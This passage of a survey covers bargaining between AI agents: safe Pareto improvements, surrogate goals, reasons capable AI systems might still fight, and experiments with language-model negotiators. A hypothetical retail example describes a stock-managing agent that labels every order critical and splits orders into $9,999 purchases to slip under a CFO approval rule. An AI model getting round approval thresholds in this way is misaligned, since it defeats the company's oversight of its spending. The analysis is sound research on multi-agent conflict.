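Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for agreements that help both parties whatever would have happened otherwise. In their story, each parliament leaves the decision about the desert to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The parliaments cannot predict what the commissions will do, and war is possible. But they can agree to give the commissions new instructions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as war, with a payoff of −3.

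| Aliceland's commission | Bobbesia's commission demands | Bobbesia's commission refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | commissions count −3, −3; countries get 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions' payoffs are the same in this game as in the game with armies, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, they now both send unarmed leaders to claim the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, each country gets what it would have got before. As long as the commissions do play the same way, the agreement cannot leave either country worse off, and the parliaments can see this without estimating how often each case occurs. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, the agreement raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

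Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement. Let $\Gamma$ be the original game, $\Gamma^s$ the game in the new instructions, and $\Pi(\cdot)$ the outcome when the representatives play a game. The agreement is safe if

$$u(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge u(\Pi(\Gamma))$$

for every player with certainty, even though nobody can predict either outcome. Two assumptions about the representatives support this conclusion. They never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions does not change how they play. They also play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete.

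The agreement needs stronger promises than the public coin does. If Bobbesia sent an army against an unarmed Aliceland, Bobbesia would get 5 and Aliceland would get −5. Each parliament's instructions must therefore apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones, and the commissions must be bound to follow them. Powell's states cannot make even simpler promises binding, so the proposal suits parties that can inspect and commit their representatives. Its designers hope that AI systems will be able to do this.

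### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals as a way to deal with threats in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named the idea a year later in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend \$100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she has wasted her money and Bob's business suffers.

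Bob could instead make his agent care as much about Alice burning \$100 as about the advertisements. Burning the money costs her the same as the advertisements, and the agent is as likely to give in, so she loses nothing by threatening that instead. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed. Preventing Alice from burning money is called a surrogate goal. To give Alice a reason to switch threats, the agent could care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

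Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and tested whether a model responded to both in the same way. One method explained the idea in the prompt, and another fine-tuned the model on matched pairs of threats. A third used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. The fourth did the same but used a fine-tuned model for the translation.

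Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method matched the two responses about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's answer unchanged whenever it detects no surrogate threat. The model that decides whether to give in is also never told that the real threat is harmless. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model. The tests measured how the threatened agent responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

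### How safe improvements can fail

The agreement is "safe" only in comparison with the original way of playing. If the parties know about the agreement in advance, they may change how they play. Once no clash can lead to war, Aliceland does best to appoint a commission that always demands the desert, since this gives it one unit more whatever Bobbesia does. Bobbesia's commission still treats a clash as war, so its best reply is always to refrain. Bobbesia then gets 0, less than the 0.75 it expected with armies.

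A party that foresees this will refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring that an agent demand no more than it would have if its counterpart had stayed out of the agreement. Other agents would have to verify what it would have done in a situation that never arose. The timing of a surrogate goal may also matter. If an agent fixes its demands before adopting one, whoever sets those demands may have no stake in the threats that follow.

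A badly chosen surrogate also weakens the agent that adopts it. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threat as a bargaining problem where carrying it out costs the target $T$ and the threatener $C$. If the threat is fully credible, the product-maximizing rule sets the ransom at $(T - C)/2$. With $T = 300$ and $C = 100$, the target pays 100. If the surrogate threat costs the threatener only 60 to carry out, the target pays 120. The two threats must therefore cost the threatener about the same. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is, which would make this hard to arrange.

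The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which replaces the old bargaining problem with a new one. Oesterheld himself has pointed out that the justification is incomplete, because an agreement that beats the default for everyone need not beat every alternative to the default. A party might still prefer another strategy, such as binding itself to an aggressive demand.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses part of this problem. Its players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If the programs make incompatible demands, they can renegotiate and replace the result with one that is better for both players. Under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers to allow renegotiation and is sure to get at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is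 worst for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards some of these conditions as open to question, in particular the condition that a player does not expect opponents who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against those who are willing.

### Weaker promises and outside bettors

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead studies improvements based on commitments that others can check after the event. The parties then don't have to verify how a representative values each outcome, which is harder to observe than its actions.

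Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use what they call token games, in which the parties write their moves on slips of paper and promise to act according to the slips. One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, each gets −9.

The drivers agree that both will actually swerve, whatever they write on their slips, which avoids a crash and produces 6 units in total. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the written choices would have brought if carried out. If both write "dare", each must end up with −9, so their total must fall from 6 to −18 and they have to give away 24 units. They sell an outside bettor the right to this payment beforehand. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 1/6, so both dare one time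 in 36, and the right is worth 24/36 = 2/3 to the bettor. If the bettor pays this much, each driver gains 1/3 for certain.

The drivers have as much reason to avoid writing "dare" as they had to avoid a crash, so their behaviour should stay the same. But they must be able to pay large sums after a bad result, somebody must make them pay, and the bettor must not influence the game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested token games without outside bettors on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements larger and much more common than under earlier methods. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they could now bargain over how to share the gains.

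### Would capable AI systems still fight?

AI systems might be able to make promises that states cannot, for example by letting others inspect copies of them or by building a successor bound to a treaty. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether this would be enough to prevent damaging conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human abilities or better. They adapt Fearon's explanations of war and, like Powell, treat a lottery over an indivisible prize (a holy site in their example) as a commitment problem.

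They give three reasons why such systems might still fail to bind themselves or share information. A system that spends time making itself transparent may fall behind its rivals. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build trustworthy successors. And some facts, such as how willing a complex system is to fight, may take too many resources to compute or verify.

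More credible promises could also cause conflicts. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If each does so before it can see the other's commitment, the demands add up to 120 percent and neither successor can back down. Each system could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clashed, but it might fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more. Clifton and colleagues therefore treat incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict that greater credibility does not remove.

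Some agents might not see conflict as a loss. A spiteful agent values the harm it does to others, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton and colleagues consider the extreme cases unlikely, but milder versions also shrink the range of deals that agents prefer to fighting. Training could produce such preferences if it rewards agents for scoring higher than their opponents, because an agent can then gain by harming a rival even if its own score falls somewhat.

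These researchers do not predict that conflict is likely. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the author expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall but finds some common arguments for this overconfident. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, is more worried about conflict between AI and people. He argues that commitment problems are especially likely in that case, and that information failures are too because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret.

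The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out. For instance, a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. The centre plans to test whether current models recommend such hasty commitments, and reports that most models it has tried reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements even when given substantial background.

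## One battery, two controllers: experiments with language-model agents

Experimenters can give today's language models opposing instructions and record what they do when their tasks require the same equipment, although nobody can yet observe a conflict between AI systems that bind their successors to treaties. Engineers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran such an experiment on a simulated power grid, where one controller's goal requires discharging the batteries in the same hour that another's requires charging them.

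*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) starts with two control programs that share the same devices. The cost program minimizes the cost of meeting demand, so it discharges the batteries when grid power is more expensive than average and charges them when it is cheaper. The resilience program preserves reserves by saving diesel fuel and keeping the batteries as full as it can. Each program has its own agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to negotiate for it. The agent can ask its program for the ideal settings, or for the least harmful way to move a given distance towards a compromise, but it does not have to reveal the program's goal.

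The test grid is a standard network with 123 connection points, to which the engineers added two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar units. They simulated the nineteenth hour of a day, with the batteries half full at the start. The agents disagree about both kinds of device.

| | Diesel generators | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's ideal | 600 kW | Discharge at 337.5 kW |
| Resilience agent's ideal | 0 kW | Charge at 337.5 kW |
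| Midpoint | 300 kW | Idle |

### Three procedures

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials with each of three procedures. In direct negotiation, the agents exchange offers. In mediation, a third language-model agent collects their proposals and suggests compromises. In the last procedure, a fixed formula replaces the mediator.

The formula computes a weighted average of the proposals, called the centroid. If $x_{i,k}$ is the list of settings that agent $i$ proposes in round $k$, the centroid is

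$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,k}\,x_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}}, \qquad w_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert x_{i,0}-c_{k-1}\rVert}{\lVert x_{i,k}-c_{k-1}\rVert}.$$

Every agent has a weight of 1 in the opening round. After that, an agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to the last centroid, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that centroid. An agent that halves the distance doubles its weight. If an agent proposes exactly the last centroid, its weight becomes infinite and the procedure ends there.

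With two agents and a single number to settle, this formula protects an agent that concedes but does not reward it. Suppose the agents open at +300 and −300, so the midpoint is 0. If the first agent then drops to +100 and the second doesn't move, a plain average would shift to −100, which penalizes the first agent for conceding. The formula gives the first agent a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, so the centroid is (3 × 100 − 300)/4 = 0. The centroid stays at the midpoint of the opening positions however much either agent concedes, as long as each stays on its own side.

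With several settings, the centroid can move because the agents can concede on different ones. In a sample exchange from Poudel and colleagues, the cost agent's second offer cuts each generator from 300 to 168 kW but leaves the batteries discharging at 315 kW in total. Under the formula, this would raise the cost agent's weight to about 1.43. If the resilience agent had not moved at all, the next centroid would have had about 198 kW of diesel power instead of 300. The cost agent's concession on diesel would also have gained it something on the batteries, which would have discharged at about 46 kW instead of standing idle.

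### Five rounds, nine rounds and no agreement

Poudel and colleagues show one randomly chosen trial for each procedure. In direct negotiation, the agents took 5 rounds to agree to run no diesel and to discharge the batteries at 99 and 136 kW. Mediation took 9 rounds.

With the fixed formula, the agents had not agreed by the 10-round limit. Both kept moving towards the centroid, but the cost agent still proposed discharging the batteries and the resilience agent still proposed charging them. The resilience agent chose a flexibility of 0.3 in the early rounds, on a scale where 1 is most flexible, and had reduced it to 0.02 by the tenth. It would accept slower charging but not discharging. The program then imposed the final centroid.

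The deal from the direct negotiation shows why the two programs could compromise even though they preferred opposite actions. Compared with the midpoint, it uses 300 kW less diesel power and 235 kW more battery power. The resilience program counts both equally, so it benefits from the 65 kW drop in total power. The cost program benefits from the trade as long as a kilowatt from the batteries saves at least 1.28 times as much as a kilowatt from the generators. Poudel and colleagues report that the cost agent was more sensitive to the batteries.

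If the agents had disagreed only about the batteries, they would have had nothing to trade. Both programs' objectives are linear, so each would have valued an idle battery exactly as much as a fair coin toss between charging and discharging at full power. If one agent accepted only states in which the batteries charge and the other only states in which they discharge, this would be a true conflict, and an idle battery would satisfy neither.

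Across all trials, each procedure gave both agents a higher average score than the midpoint did. Scores range from 0, the worst possible result for an agent, to 1, the best.

| Procedure | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation also has the largest product of gains over the midpoint. According to Poudel and colleagues, it reached deals that neither agent could improve without harming the other, but the results varied widely and often favoured one side. They found that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer, but less efficient. The fairness claim must be based on the individual trials, since the two averages differ most under the mediator.

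Under its published instructions, the cost agent must move its proposals towards the latest centroid and can decide only how far. The experiment therefore shows how well agents find a compromise when their designers have told them to look for one, not whether they would choose to compromise on their own.

### Robots that only need to agree on a name

The robots in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, a McGill University study, also compete, in this case for the same grid cell, but they share the goal of having the team finish as early as possible.

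Each robot queries its own copy of a language model, which names the robot that should get the cell without access to the other copies' answers. If all the copies name the same robot, that robot gets the cell. Otherwise the robots wait one step and try again, with the candidates listed in reverse order. If the copies still disagree, the robots wait another step and a random draw determines which robot gets the cell.

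The researchers ran seven models on 100 maps with two to six robots each, five times per map, which produced 8,511 conflicts. First-round agreement ranged from 60.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0 percent for Gemma 4 12B, and five of the seven models exceeded 90 percent. Llama 3.1 8B needed the random draw in 16.3 percent of its conflicts and Gemma 4 12B in none.

These rates are high because the robots share a goal, even when their claims to a cell conflict. In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from cell G and 5 from cell H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. If robot 1 takes it, the last robot arrives after 8 steps, and if robot 2 takes it, after 5. Both robots therefore have the same reason to name robot 2.

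If each robot's only goal were to shorten its own journey, taking cell G would save robot 1 2 steps and robot 2 4 steps. Each would then prefer to have the cell, and guessing the other's answer well would no longer be enough for them to agree. The McGill results are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a true conflict. All the robots in a trial also used the same model, which makes a shared answer easier to reach.

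### Drivers who demand more each round

Agents that represent different interests do worse. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, had one agent bargain for all the autonomous vehicles on a road and another for all the human-driven ones. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small model. In each round, each agent claimed a share of the road, and they reached a deal as soon as the claims totaled 100 percent or less. After five rounds without a deal, each side got a share proportional to its traffic density.

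Of 1,080 trials, 330 ended in deadlock. Whether the agents agreed depended mostly on their instructions. They agreed in about 30 percent of trials when both were told to seek as much road as possible, and in almost 100 percent when both were told to seek a fair division.

Deadlock lost about a third of the value at stake. Each round of delay reduces the value of any outcome by a tenth, so the fallback after five rounds keeps only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of its value. If the two sides have equal densities, the fallback is worth about 33 points out of 100 to each, and both do better with any first-round division that gives each of them more than that. The agents had the densities, the fallback and the discount, so they could have worked this out, yet equal densities had the lowest rate of agreement, 57.5 percent.

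In one trial that ended in deadlock, the claims totaled 105 percent in the first round, so conceding 5 points would have been enough. The total then rose to 113, 115, 130 and finally 142 percent. Raising a claim could not improve the fallback, which depended only on the densities.

Zhou and colleagues define conflict escalation as an agent raising its claim straight after the other has criticized its position or pressed it to give way. This happened at least once in all 330 deadlocks but in only 20 of the 750 agreements. The comparison exaggerates the difference because deadlocked trials ran for more rounds, which gave escalation more chances to occur. Harsh language by itself was a poor predictor of the outcome. After one agent pressed the other to concede, the reply was about as confrontational in trials that reached agreement as in trials that did not. However, the agent under pressure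 lowered its claim 52 percent of the time in trials that reached agreement, compared with 24 percent in deadlocked trials.

### Recognizing that there is no deal

In all three experiments, some outcome would have been good for both sides. An agent in a true conflict needs a different skill, which is to notice that none of the deals on offer is acceptable and then refuse.

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a negotiation test called TERMS-Bench to have 13 language models haggle over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. In 600 of each model's 1,800 episodes, no price could satisfy both sides because the buyer's highest acceptable price was below the seller's lowest. Twelve models never made a deal in these episodes, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one.

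This result is less impressive than it looks. The simulated party never goes beyond its own limit, so a bad deal could happen only if the model broke the limit in its instructions. Three simple programs that concede a fixed percentage each round also had a perfect record, as did GPT-4o-mini, which failed to close almost half of the possible deals. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model explicitly recognized that no deal was possible and ended the talks, and the models differed much more on this measure. GLM-5.1 even made offers beyond its own limit in some of these episodes.

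Models can do much worse when several parties negotiate and a deal is the expected result. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) measures how often agreements gave a party less than it would have had without a deal. With reasoning off, the rate was 45.9 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 67.8 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. With reasoning on, the rates fell to zero and 14.7 percent, respectively. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at the highest reasoning setting available, which may help explain their better results.

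Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models that negotiate on a person's behalf, for example over a refund or a rent deposit. In a tenth of the scenarios, walking away is the only correct result. The models handled between 6 and 75 percent of all scenarios correctly, but this score also covers duties such as keeping the person's secrets, so it is weaker evidence about walking away. A scripted agent that never conceded got 13 percent of the scenarios right, mostly those with nothing to agree on, which shows that an agent can reach the correct result without recognizing that no agreement is possible.

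The opposite mistake is to leave without a deal when a good one exists. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, studied three representatives who choose among four plans. One asks for a plan, another decides which plan to put to the vote, and all three must approve it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second representative requested a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60, but the first put forward one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it.

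The voters, all copies of Qwen3-Next-80B, judged the offers well. Over 120 votes, they approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the party that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. The decision was easy because each voter saw its own payoff next to its fallback. The failures came from the representative who chose the plan. It reached a deal that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games without help, and in 31 when the display showed how many groups would gain from each plan. So when language-model agents fail to agree, their goals may still be compatible.

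A high rate of agreement is no better as a measure. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, raised the rate to 100 percent for two Llama models by making them follow a formal sequence of offers and acceptances, but every negotiation in that test had a possible deal that benefited both sides. In a true conflict, where the only deal on offer is to give up one's goal for nothing, an agent that always agrees would be defective.

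### The experiment nobody has run here

None of these experiments reproduces the encounter between the two robots with the white and black blocks. The battery agents value partial success, the McGill robots are a team, and the drivers divide a road that can be split at any point. The parties in the no-deal tests can only trade or leave.

A direct test would give two language models all-or-nothing goals that exclude each other and let them propose whatever they like. It would show whether they suggest a coin toss, whether they think of sharing useful work before the toss, and whether the loser stands aside afterwards. The experiments on broken promises suggest that standing aside would be the hardest step. Whether the two agents ran on different models would also matter, since the battery agents, the robots, the drivers and Ali's representatives all negotiated with copies of themselves.

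### Escalation without a fallback

When nobody has specified how to resolve disagreements between agents, each has a reason to act first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical retail company. One agent manages stock and tries to have every product available when customers order it, while another manages cash and tries to minimize the money tied up in unsold goods.

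1. A product occasionally sells out, so the stock agent orders enough to keep three months' supply in reserve.
2. The cash agent sees money tied up in slow-moving goods and delays the orders.
3. The stock agent marks every order as critical to force it through.
4. The cash agent requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order above \$10,000.
5. The stock agent splits large orders into purchases of \$9,999.

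The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses, even though each agent does well on its own measure. This story isn't based on an experiment, but it shows the same pattern as the drivers' rising claims, except that the agents escalate through actions instead of words. Because one company owns both agents, it could end the contest by stating how much a missed sale costs compared with a dollar tied up in stock. Two independent owners would not have that option.

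### What happens if the talks fail

The experiments use four fallback rules: the random draw for the robots, the weighted average for the batteries, the proportional share for the road, and fixed priority. The McGill researchers used fixed priority as a comparison, giving a contested cell to the robot with the lowest number.

A fallback rule matters even when the agents never use it, because it is the baseline for any deal. Suppose that $A_1$ and $A_2$ can divide 100 units as they like, but lose 10 of them if they fail to agree. The product-maximizing rule gives each agent what it would get under the fallback rule, plus half of the 10 units they save by agreeing.

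| Fallback rule | Expected result if talks fail | Deal under the product-maximizing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 45 and 45 | 50 and 50 |
| Proportional share, with $A_1$ three times as large | 67.5 and 22.5 | 72.5 and 27.5 |
| Fixed priority for $A_1$ | 90 and 0 | 95 and 5 |
| Weighted average | Depends on the proposals | Depends on the proposals |

With fixed priority, $A_1$ can refuse nearly any offer, almost like the office-mate who already has the window open. If the prize is indivisible and the agents cannot pay each other, $A_1$ has no reason to negotiate at all. A random draw, by contrast, leaves both agents something to gain from a compromise. For example, each battery agent would have expected a score of 0.5 from a coin toss between their ideal settings, so both would still have preferred the average result of direct negotiation.

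Fixed priority also doesn't account for how much the losing side gives up. In the example with cells G and H, it sends robot 1 to G, and the team needs 8 steps instead of 5. For all seven models, the robots finished sooner when the language models chose who should yield, by an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps. The number of trials not finished within 100 steps fell from 37 to 9. But the priority rule needs no language model, never produces a disagreement and adds no waiting time.

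The weighted average is the only one of the four that the agents' proposals can change. The battery formula protects an agent that concedes later, but the first midpoint depends entirely on the opening proposals, so an agent could gain by opening with an extreme one. This was not possible on the test grid because both agents' ideal settings were already at the limits of the equipment.

Agents also respond to the fallback they expect, which may not be the real one. The cost agent's instructions warned that if the talks failed within 10 rounds, it would "not be considered in the future". In the trial with the fixed formula, failure actually meant only that the last centroid took effect. An agent that believes such a warning has a reason to concede more than it otherwise would, so any measurement of how cooperative the agents are will partly reflect the warning.

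### Laws that settle the matter in advance

Designers can also set rules before agents meet, so that the agents have less to negotiate. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, asks which such rules self-interested agents would obey.

He defines a social law as a restriction on what the agents may do, such as a traffic rule. A convention is a social law that leaves each agent exactly one course of action. A social law is useful if it leaves each agent at least one strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least some threshold $t$, as long as the other agent obeys. It is stable if, again as long as the other agent obeys, all the allowed strategies guarantee an agent the same payoff and no forbidden strategy guarantees more.

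The robots' priority rule is a stable convention in this sense. The McGill researchers add a penalty to the payoff when two robots claim the same cell and a smaller one when no robot claims it. In the example, the rule leads to a cost of 8, which would rise to 10 if robot 2 claimed G anyway and to 11 if robot 1 declined it. The opposite rule, which gives G to robot 2, is also stable and has a cost of only 5, so stability doesn't guarantee that a rule is good.

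A law that leaves agents some freedom can be stable even when no convention is. In a game like one Tennenholtz uses, two investors each choose among options A, B, C and D. If both stay with A or B, each earns 1. An investor who switches to C earns 2 if the other has chosen B but nothing if the other has chosen A, and the payoffs for D are reversed. A convention that both choose A fails, because either could switch to D and earn 2. But a law that only forbids C and D is stable. Neither investor knows whether the other will choose A or B, so switching to C or D might earn nothing, while obeying guarantees 1.

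Some games have no stable law at any threshold. Suppose one agent wants both to choose the same action, the other wants them to choose different ones, and all the payoffs differ. Whatever pair of actions the law prescribes, one agent does better by switching. If the law leaves the choice open, one of the allowed actions guarantees more than the other, which stability rules out. Deciding whether a game has a stable law is NP-complete in general, although it becomes manageable if one agent has far fewer strategies than the other. Checking for a stable convention is easy, because there are only as many candidates as pairs of actions.

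All of this assumes that agents judge a strategy by its worst possible result. Tennenholtz defends this assumption for agents that have contracted to guarantee a result, such as a robot working for a paying client. The assumption does not fit agents that maximize expected utility, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's do. If such an investor believed that the other would choose B 60 percent of the time, it would expect to get 1.2 on average by switching to C, so it would break the law.

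A social law can keep agents out of a true conflict, for example by giving each controller its own battery. Once a conflict exists, a law can only settle who gives way. Tennenholtz's agents consider only the worst case, which in a fair coin toss is losing. They would therefore see no value in an immediate toss and would refuse any deal in which the loser has to work.
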